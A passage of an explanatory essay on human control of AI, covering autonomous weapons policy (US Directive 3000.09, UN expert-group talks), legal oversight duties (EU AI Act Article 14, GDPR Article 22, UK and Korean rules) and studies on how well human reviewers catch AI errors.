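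Wood accepts that precautions must increase as a weapon gets further from its launch in time and space. The commander could shorten the flight, shrink the area or cap the number of strikes. The commander could also keep a radio link so that somebody looks before the weapon dives, but an enemy can jam it, which is one reason armed forces want weapons that don't need one. The link allows a near-time decision, and if the flight is very short, the launch is already one. The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems about most weapons anyone would call well controlled. They mainly disagree about long searches that nobody can interrupt.

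### More targets than anyone can examine

An officer now receives a list of targets from an AI system that has sorted through intercepted calls, images and movement records. No strike goes ahead until the officer approves it. If the list has ninety names and the officer has an hour, the officer has forty seconds for each name, including the time to open the file.

On paper, this case meets the demand for a near-time human decision better than either of the others. Yet Asaro would presumably not accept it, since Asaro asks for a considered judgement and the officer has no time to make one. Wood also rejects it, calling such software "will-offloading" when people defer to it, as opposed to "will-extending" tools that carry out what a person has already decided. Much of the problem is that the machine's answer comes first and shapes what the officer thinks afterwards. An officer who trusts the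 software more than their own judgement will increasingly just agree with it. So a weapon that nobody can recall may be under better control than a list that a person approves line by line.

Wood considers the objection that a senior officer set the criteria for the list just as a commander sets the limits for a weapon, so the two cases should not differ in control. Wood answers that they differ in kind, because a commander who is about to lose contact with a weapon has to think through the whole engagement beforehand, while users of the list leave that work to the machine. But a commander could accept the weapon's default settings and launch without thinking the engagement through, and a careful senior officer could test the list software, measure its errors and forbid its use near hospitals. The difference seems to lie in whether anybody did this work, and it is also unclear whether whoever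 set the benefits office's rule on double paydays did such work.

### Three things control might be for

People who ask for human control over weapons may want it to prevent malfunctions, to keep someone accountable, or to leave decisions about life and death to people. Much of the disagreement about when humans must exercise control comes from treating these aims as if they were the same.

Prior control is good at preventing malfunctions. Engineers can test a weapon against decoys and bad weather, and limits on range and time reduce the harm from errors they miss. On the ship, a person at the trigger would add little. But where someone can watch the weapon and has minutes to act, they are a useful second safeguard, particularly against faults nobody thought to test for. Preventing malfunctions is therefore a reason to keep a stop button wherever there is time to use one.

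Prior control can also serve accountability, sometimes better than a decision at the last moment. A commander who signed the launch order after a day studying the weapon, the map and the forecast is a fairer person to blame than a gunner who had three seconds or an officer who had forty. Prior control is harder when weapons are networked. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Aurel Sari, describes systems in which one sensor spots a candidate target, another component validates it and whichever weapon is suitable fires. These roles may change with the circumstances, so people may not know in advance what the "weapon" will consist of, and a commander can hardly foresee the behaviour of a combination that does not exist yet. Even then, a state can require someone to approve the network and answer for it.

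The third aim is harder to meet. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) write in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that the most pressing question is whether an autonomous system may ever decide independently to take a human life. They soon turn to accountability, but even a perfect record of who launched what would not settle that question, because someone who thinks a machine should not choose whom to kill would still object when the officer who activated it is known.

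Wood argues that machines choose nothing and only execute processes. On this view, if a soldier wants every armoured vehicle in a grid square destroyed, each one is hit because the soldier willed it. Wood may be right that no machine decided to kill the people in a particular vehicle, but it is doubtful that any person did either. The soldier decided to destroy whatever fit a description, and nobody considered whether the people in that vehicle were trying to surrender.

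The best reply is that artillery crews don't consider individuals either when they shell a wood with soldiers in it. Taken strictly, the third aim would condemn a good deal of ordinary warfare. A weaker version would require only that somebody decide, on current information, to attack a particular place or group. The shelling could meet that requirement, but a six-hour search for anything tank-shaped could not. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. This would protect a soldier on foot from being targeted directly by an autonomous weapon, but would do little to protect the crew of a tank.

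### The American standard

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has never adopted "meaningful human control" as its test. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and it was still US policy in the spring of 2026. Congress now requires notice of any change to the directive within thirty days.

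The American standard calls for "appropriate" human judgment rather than "meaningful" human control. The United States explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is meant to be flexible, because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a weapon. "Meaningful" is no more precise, but Article 36 used it to assert that there is a minimum. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a report in a South Korean news magazine, says that Pakistan's delegation to the UN talks distinguished judgment from control. Judgment concerns whether the target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. Control is the ability to act on that judgment by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. The American standard requires judgment but leaves open whether a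 person must also have control. It requires human involvement in how, when, where and why a force uses a weapon, but does not require anyone to operate the weapon by hand.

This is close to Roorda's position, with some administrative requirements added. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Most autonomous weapons that can kill need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. The missile-defence system could meet these requirements, and so could the loitering munition if its limits were tight enough to satisfy the reviewers.

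The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover software that only recommends targets, such as the software that produces the officer's list. If a person selects each target, the weapon that strikes it counts as semi-autonomous, however little the person knew about the target. The directive's special rules are therefore lightest in this case, even though the human decision here may involve the least judgment.

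### What governments agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. Since 2024, a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has worked from a single draft. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (2025), stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. Wood suggests that some states found "meaningful human control" too politicised, and regards the new wording as its successor.

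The draft listed measures that states should take to secure this control:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of what the law requires;
- effects that those responsible can anticipate and control, through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements;
- no significant change by the weapon to its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables itself;
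- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

Nearly all of this is prior control. Even the fourth measure does not need a person at the moment of action, since a weapon that disables itself would satisfy it.

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, after late changes. As quoted by EJIL: Talk!, the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can find, choose and attack targets with deadly effect "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people give it a category of targets and it picks the objects within that category. The case is different when the attackers have themselves identified a particular formation. On this reading, the loitering munition is autonomous when it searches for tanks in general, but perhaps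 not when it pursues one column that an officer has picked out.

The adopted text changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Hankyoreh 21 reports that this was among the most contested points of the final week. Portugal, Pakistan and others wanted to keep the earlier order because "human" no longer describes "control" in the new one, so the text could be read as allowing control by a machine. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

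The experts also dropped the limit on the number of engagements and the requirement that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. They removed a ban on use where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack. Israel had objected that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm based on the available information, but does not require users to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States considered the ban redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria replied that the ban had long been in the text without objection. These deletions weaken the case for prior control more than the case for near-time decisions, because Roorda and Wood both rely on commanders being able to foresee what the weapons they launch will do. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights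 Watch nevertheless judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the members gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and they put off deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and its procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia had called human control an important element of complying with the law but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting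 Parties*. If each state could choose these for itself, a promise of human control would commit it to very little.

Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and that the Swiss chair called the agreement a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention, where a single objector could not block a text. Governments used such a process to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. Most states have joined the resulting treaty, but the United States and Russia have not.

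## Human oversight as a reviewer's power to intervene

Outside warfare, lawmakers have mostly tried to secure human control by assigning someone to watch a system and intervene when it goes wrong. Under Gaube and colleagues' definition, such human oversight is deliberate, and people intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law gives them reason to. A clerk who notices the cleaner's second payday while looking for something else has helped her, but this isn't oversight, because nobody gave the clerk that task.

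The least demanding way for a person to reduce harm from an AI system is handover, in which they take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder, because the system keeps running and the person has to notice that an output is wrong. What Gaube and colleagues call synergy is the hardest. The person has to override the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, ideally so well that person and system together outperform either alone. Of the three, only synergy accounts for the harm reviewers do when they override a correct output.

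### Three layers around a head scan

Gaube and colleagues illustrate their framework with an AI tool that reads CT scans of the head. It highlights suspicious regions and gives the probability of an acute bleed. A radiologist or emergency doctor looks at the images and the tool's flags and decides what to do. Together with the hospital's protocols, the tool and its users make up the task layer. Around it is an oversight layer, made up of people whose job is to prevent missed bleeds, late diagnoses and unnecessary procedures. They work at different distances from the patient:

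- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist corrects a mistake in the tool's report on one patient.
- Systemic oversight looks at many cases and changes the tool or the work around it. A designer notices that the tool's accuracy is drifting and retrains it.
- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

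People in every layer follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and they can pass a problem to another layer. For example, the radiologist overrides one false alarm and reports it. A clinical safety officer finds that similar false alarms are accumulating, and a committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients.

The benefits office example shows why one layer of review is not enough. Suppose that forty officials each get one early-payday case in the week before a public holiday. Each official sees a single high score and can at most reject one recommendation. A colleague who pulls up all forty files can see that every claimant was paid early and have the rule changed before the next holiday. But the colleague will look only if some official has a way to report a suspicious case and somebody reads the report. Adding people does not guarantee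 this. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that two officially designated overseers might each leave the job to the other.

### What the reviewer needs

The best-known account of what an individual reviewer needs comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions.

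The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much is needed depends on the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone reviewing university applications may only need to be able to disregard the system's advice and report problems to its provider. A broken stop button gives no causal power, and neither does an objection that the office ignores by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options".

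Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve. The reviewer doesn't need to know everything. The benefits official, for example, needs the payslips but could manage without the scoring formula.

Self-control, a condition modelled on Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, means being able to choose any available course of action and follow through. Alcohol, lack of sleep or boredom can take it away. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails even though the screen shows everything and the stop button works.

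The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the reviewer has to want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This reviewer has power, knowledge and self-control but still makes things worse.

On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

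Sterz and colleagues judge oversight by the state of the reviewer, while Gaube and colleagues judge it by the harm that people prevent, so a reviewer can meet one standard and fail the other. A resentful official who opens every payslip only because auditors recheck a tenth of the cases may catch more mistakes than a devoted colleague who trusts the software. If fear of the auditors counts as a fitting intention, meeting that condition reveals little about the official's motives. The four conditions seem more useful as a checklist for employers, because an agency can check them before anyone gets hurt, whereas harms that never happened are hard to count.

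The checklist mostly leads back to how the agency has designed the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into work design, connects causal power to whether reviewers find their contribution meaningful, and epistemic access to whether they can master the work. Sterz and colleagues describe several ways in which an employer can undermine a reviewer:

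- Conflicting roles. A personnel manager who must pick the best candidates and also correct unfair rankings may find that one task gets in the way of the other. The benefits official has the same problem with the afternoon's target.
- Lopsided paperwork. Having to explain a decision can make people more careful. But if only an override requires a written report, an unsure official has a reason to sign.
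- Showing the score first. A high score makes people notice whatever agrees with it. The office could withhold the score until the official has formed a view.

### Article 14, duty by duty

The European Union's AI Act turns this frame into law for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. The software in the benefits office would therefore fall under the Act if the office were in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current official text, requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for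 the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out.

The fourth paragraph lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The middle column below follows Sterz and colleagues in matching these abilities to their conditions.

| What the reviewer must be able to do | Condition it serves | What it could mean in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Epistemic access | Knowing that early paydays cause false matches |
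| (b) Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output | Epistemic access and self-control | Noticing that the last sixty signatures took ten seconds each |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | Knowing that a high score means the records disagree, and does not show that anybody lied |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control | Keeping the cleaner's payments going |
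| (e) Intervene in the system or bring it to a safe halt | Causal power and self-control | Suspending all recommendations while payments continue |

Each item applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider may be able to justify leaving one out. The provider must make the five abilities possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider has probably failed if its software can't show the official the payslips. If the software can show them but the office allows forty seconds for each case, the deployer has probably failed.

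Both articles require organisations to give the official certain powers, but neither places a duty on the official. Any duty to use those powers has to come from the employer or from other law, such as an administrator's duty to inquire into the facts. This seems right, because a legal duty on the official would make it easy for both organisations to pass the blame to them.

Sterz and colleagues regard the list of abilities as a loose collection. Some items are concrete, such as a stop button, and others are vague, such as a proper understanding of the system's limits. The list includes automation bias but not exhaustion or other biases that affect reviewers just as much. It has almost nothing on intentions, although Sterz and colleagues expect the Act's heavy penalties to encourage compliance. Those penalties fall on organisations, and each member state decides how far to fine its own public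 authorities, so they may do little to motivate an official. The list also covers the system's output but not its input, which is the most relevant omission for the cleaner. Her problem was in the input, a payment dated a few days early, so an official could interpret the resulting score perfectly and still stop her money.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, which could exempt many of the most likely users. Separate verification is important because if the second person can see that the first has confirmed the match, each may rely on the other, as in the hiring example.

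Under one of its recitals, the Act does not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. If the benefits office replaced its scoring model with a fixed rule of that kind, Article 14 would probably no longer apply.

Nor does Article 14 bind anyone yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it less than a week before that date. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The dates are now:

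- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits, hiring and policing;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices;
- 2 August 2030 at the latest for older systems intended for public authorities.

For other older systems, the rules apply only if someone significantly changes the design after the relevant date. An agency that installs its benefits software in 2027 could therefore run it until the summer of 2030 without meeting Article 14, as long as it makes no significant design changes. This gives the agency a reason not to fix a bad rule in the software, because the fix might count as a significant change.

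### When a person's part in a decision counts

Until then, claimants in Europe have to rely mainly on data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

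The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an agency could add a signature and say that a human decided. The EU's data protection authorities have tried to close it in their guidelines. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a Dutch consultation document, quotes the guidelines as saying that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". They require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. The official in the benefits office has the authority but never sees the relevant data.

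Courts have also examined whether human review was more than a formality. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's account that a specialist team had reviewed the suspected fraud of drivers whose accounts it had deactivated. In April 2023 the appeal court disagreed. It held that Uber had not shown that human involvement was much more than symbolic, partly because the company had not made clear its reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. This put the burden of proof on the organisation that had the records. A driver or a claimant can hardly prove how long a reviewer looked at a file.

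The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer for the score, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated it and SCHUFA did not refuse the loan.

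The SCHUFA case concerned two companies, but its reasoning may extend to a single agency in which one department produces scores and another signs the decisions. If so, the official's signature wouldn't matter much, and the question would be how far the score determines the outcome, which could be measured. Officials who follow 99 per cent of high scores and can't explain the exceptions are drawing strongly on the score. A high rate of agreement alone is not proof, though, because careful officials would also agree with good software most of the time. The agency would need to show what its officials do when the score is wrong.

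### The new British rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, whose safeguards have been in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make such decisions much more freely, except when they use sensitive data, such as the health records involved in many disability claims. In return, they must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows a minister to specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, so a government could raise the standard or declare that the official's signature is enough.

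The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, applies the test to recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*. It says that people who make the final decision to progress or reject each candidate are meaningfully involved. This has to cover every candidate, including those with low scores, so an employer who reads only the top twenty applications isn't meaningfully involved in rejecting the rest. Helping to design or configure the model isn't enough, because data protection law requires somebody to take part in the decision about each applicant. The case for controlling weapons in advance, by contrast, counts design and planning as control. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a legal commentary, adds that the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. A reviewer who reads the cleaner's file after the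 payment has stopped may provide a remedy, but has not taken part in the decision to stop it.

These rules give human review two functions that fit together poorly. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London's public sector, explains that review determines whether a decision counts as solely automated, and that the law may also require review as a safeguard. So if the agency can show that its official was meaningfully involved, the claimant loses the special right to human intervention, on the assumption that she has already had it. The agency therefore has a reason to make the official's sign-off sound as thorough as possible. The guide notes that other laws often still impose duties of review and transparency on decisions outside Article 22. But the cleaner would be better off with a right to a second review that applied however adequate the first one was.

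Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a higher standard. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee says a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. This matters because an informed and independent official whose manager reverses every override would meet the committee's standard but have no effect on the decisions.

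The committee also thinks that the law lets technology companies pass too much liability to the organisations that use their systems. It recommends a dedicated AI Bill with duties for everyone in the supply chain. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026), organisations would have to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and explain what they use it for. The claimant needs this disclosure before anything else, since she can't challenge AI's part in a decision without knowing that AI was involved. These are only recommendations, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline for the government's response has passed with no commitments.

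### A different line in South Korea

South Korea has a general oversight rule like Europe's, but much shorter. Article 34 of its framework act on AI, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that supply "high-impact" AI to arrange for humans to manage and supervise it. The act lists this duty alongside risk management, explanations, user protection and record-keeping, but includes nothing like the five abilities in Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

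Article 20 of an older statute, the General Act on Public Administration, lets an agency issue decisions through a fully automated system, including one that uses AI, but only where a statute provides for it and the agency has no discretion. The Personal Information Protection Act lets people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, but this right doesn't cover government decisions automated under Article 20.

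This Korean rule applies according to the kind of decision, whereas European law depends on what a person did in a particular case. If a claimant loses a payment automatically once her income passes the limit, the agency has no discretion and a statute could leave the decision to software. If the law allows the agency to choose between stopping a family's money in December and recovering it slowly, a person has to choose. The Korean rule is easier to check, because a lawyer can usually tell from the statute whether there is discretion, without investigating what the official did. But it would not help the cleaner, because whether she earned too much is a question of fact that involves no discretion, and the software got it wrong. The rule therefore needs some other safeguard against such mistakes.

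### What an agency would have to build

An agency that applied this frame would first choose reviewers for their knowledge of benefits, train them on cases the software got wrong, and protect them from targets that reward quick agreement. The training requirement in Article 26 is now more important because the 2026 amendments replaced a broader duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning.

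This is expensive. If the software recommends stopping payments to four hundred claimants a day and a proper review takes fifteen minutes, the agency needs a hundred hours of review each day, or about thirteen full-time officials. That may use up much of the saving that justified the software. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a tool could pick out the outputs that most need review, which would give reviewers more time for each. But by the ICO's reasoning, a claimant whose payments stop without a review has received an automated decision. The agency could give those claimants the full safeguards, or it could continue payments automatically and have officials review only the proposed stops, where a mistake does the most harm.

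Someone also needs the power to stop the whole system. The official can protect one claimant, but if forty false matches arrive in one afternoon, a manager must be able to halt all recommendations without waiting for the supplier. The manager also needs a plan for the time the software is off, because claimants still have rent to pay. For benefits, the safe default is presumably to continue payments.

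Logs connect the three layers. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must normally keep those logs for at least six months. A useful record would also show what the official saw, how long they had the file open and why they agreed or disagreed with the system. Auditors could then find the forty early paydays, and a court could judge whether a signature was more than symbolic. The records would also let a manager rank officials by speed, so the agency would have to restrict who may use them and for what.

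The last institution is an appeal to someone other than the first reviewer. The person hearing it should see the payslips and be able to restore the money at once. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight is better understood through relations between people than through the link between one reviewer and one system. In an appeal, for example, the cleaner knows why she was paid twice in a month, so a phone call to her may improve the decision more than a better explanation on the official's screen. Appeals can also inform systemic oversight if the people who hear them talk to those who maintain the rules.

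The main advantage of these arrangements for the claimant is that a particular organisation owes her a competent review, and she can seek redress if the review goes wrong. A promise that AI will serve human values gives her nothing comparable to enforce. The duties are also specific enough for an inspector to test, though the inspector must still decide how much training or time is sufficient.

But a reviewer works within a purpose that somebody else has chosen. Article 14 covers risks from using a system for its "intended purpose" or misusing it in foreseeable ways, and the Act defines that purpose as the use the provider intends. An official can protect the cleaner from a false match but has no say in whether the agency searches for overpayments or for people who claim too little. Systemic overseers have somewhat more freedom. The hospital committee could restrict the scanning tool to some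 patients, and a similar body could bar the benefits software from proposing stops in December. But in Gaube and colleagues' account, these overseers align the system with goals already set for oversight, and whoever sets those goals must weigh a family's hardship against the cost of overpayments.

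## How well human reviewers catch errors

Even a trained official who has the full case file and the means to stop a decision can protect the cleaner only if they notice that her income has not doubled. Green (2021) criticised lawmakers for assuming that reviewers would notice such errors, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green collected 41 policy documents on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, fourteen emphasised that staff keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. The documents often invoked rights and dignity but rarely cited evidence that a reviewer protects either.

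Green's case against these policies has four steps:

1. The policies let an agency use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees its decisions.
2. People mostly cannot do this. They accept wrong outputs, and when they override the system, they often override right ones.
3. So adding a person does not remove the risks that worried lawmakers in the first place.
4. But it makes a flawed system look safe, and when the system fails, the blame falls on front-line staff instead of on the leaders who chose it and the companies that sold it.

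Green concludes that governments should stop relying on human oversight to prevent harm. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement of a single output as the system produces it, so the argument does not apply to a safety officer who studies hundreds of cases at once. The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Much of Green's evidence for that step came from older automation and simple risk scores, but researchers have since run similar tests with language models.

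### Doctors who get wrong advice

Automation bias can lead an official to miss a problem because the software did not flag it, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. Researchers often test for the second mistake by planting errors in the software's advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of this kind, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI and questioning its output, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw the unaltered suggestions scored 85 per cent. The course evidently did not fully protect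 them from being misled. But every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the results don't show whether those given the flawed suggestions would have done better without AI.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions unaided. They then saw an AI tool's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

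In 48 cases the doctor had been right and the tool was wrong. When the doctor thought that none of the sources supported the tool, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the tool, the doctor kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, but they suggest that checking the sources can mislead a reviewer. The benefits official could be misled in the same way, because the payroll record does show two payments in one month, which looks like proof that the software is right.

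Other studies found less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. Good advice corrected a wrong judgement less often, 29 times. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a larger trial, in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

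The results may vary partly because some participants care more about the task than others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had used online crowdworkers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the questions. Where experts did work they were used to, the bias was much weaker or absent. This weakens the case against reviewers in general, but it offers the cleaner little reassurance, because an official with a target of four hundred signatures may be more like the crowdworkers than the pathologist.

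### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than a hundred experiments comparing people working with AI to each working alone. Most of the experiments used AI from before the chatbot era. On average, the pair performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pair did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

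*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. It covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. Results varied greatly between experiments, and many of the tasks had little to do with checking.

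The same doctors can do better with an AI tool than without it and still do worse than the tool alone. Chanda and colleagues published counts from which their tool's accuracy works out at 87.5 per cent (644 of 736 cases). Using the tool raised the doctors' accuracy by almost 12 percentage points, but they were still 5 points less accurate than the tool. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a recent randomised trial with a similar pattern, in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses but the doctors did not reliably outperform the AI.

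A company that sells the benefits software can truthfully say that officials make better decisions with it than without it. But an agency that relies on human oversight is claiming that an official's review improves on the software's own decisions, and there is much weaker evidence for that.

### When review adds errors

Suppose the benefits software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 40 per cent of the wrong ones, so 30 remain. The reviewer also wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the 950 right ones, which adds 19 new errors. The office has paid for 1,000 reviews and reduced its errors from 50 to 49.

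Then the developers improve the software, and only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong. The same reviewer corrects 4 of them but wrongly changes about 20 of the 990 correct ones, so the number of errors rises from 10 to about 26.

To state this generally, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review it is *e*(1 − *d*) + *f*(1 − *e*), because some errors survive and the reviewer adds others. Review therefore reduces errors only if

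*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

For this reviewer, the break-even point is a software error rate of about 4.8 per cent. If the software is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors must overturn fewer than about 0.4 per cent of the correct recommendations, or one in 250, to reduce errors overall. This limit falls further as the software improves.

The dermatology study provides real numbers for the formula. The tool was wrong in 92 cases, and the doctors reached the right answer in 31 of them, so *d* was 34 per cent. The tool was right in 644 cases, and the doctors reached a wrong answer in 67 of them, so *f* was about 10 per cent. If we treat the doctors as reviewers, they finished with 128 errors, compared with the tool's 92. But nobody had appointed them as reviewers, and without the tool they would have made 215 errors.

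The rule assumes that each case has one right answer, that overriding a wrong recommendation produces that answer, and that someone reviews every case. It also assumes that *d* and *f* stay the same when the software improves, which is doubtful. A reviewer who rarely sees an error may stop looking for them or learn not to override the software, and the errors that survive an upgrade are probably harder to spot. The rule also treats errors as unrelated, although a reviewer who reports one early payday may prevent many more false matches.

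It also counts all errors as equally bad, which they aren't. Let *A* be the harm when a wrong recommendation goes through and *B* the harm when a reviewer overturns a right one. Review then does more good than harm only if

*d* × *e* × *A* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *B*

In the benefits office, every recommendation is to stop a payment, so when the reviewer misses an error, somebody loses money they are entitled to. Wrongly overturning a recommendation lets an improper payment continue, though the office may recover the money later. With the improved software, the reviewer spares 4 people a wrongful stop and lets about 20 wrongful payments continue. That is worth it if a wrongful stop is at least five times as bad as a wrongful payment, which seems plausible when the money is for rent. An agency could defend review on these grounds even though it raises the number of errors, but it would have to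 state how much worse it considers a wrongful stop and include the reviewer's salary in the comparison.

### Override rates in public agencies

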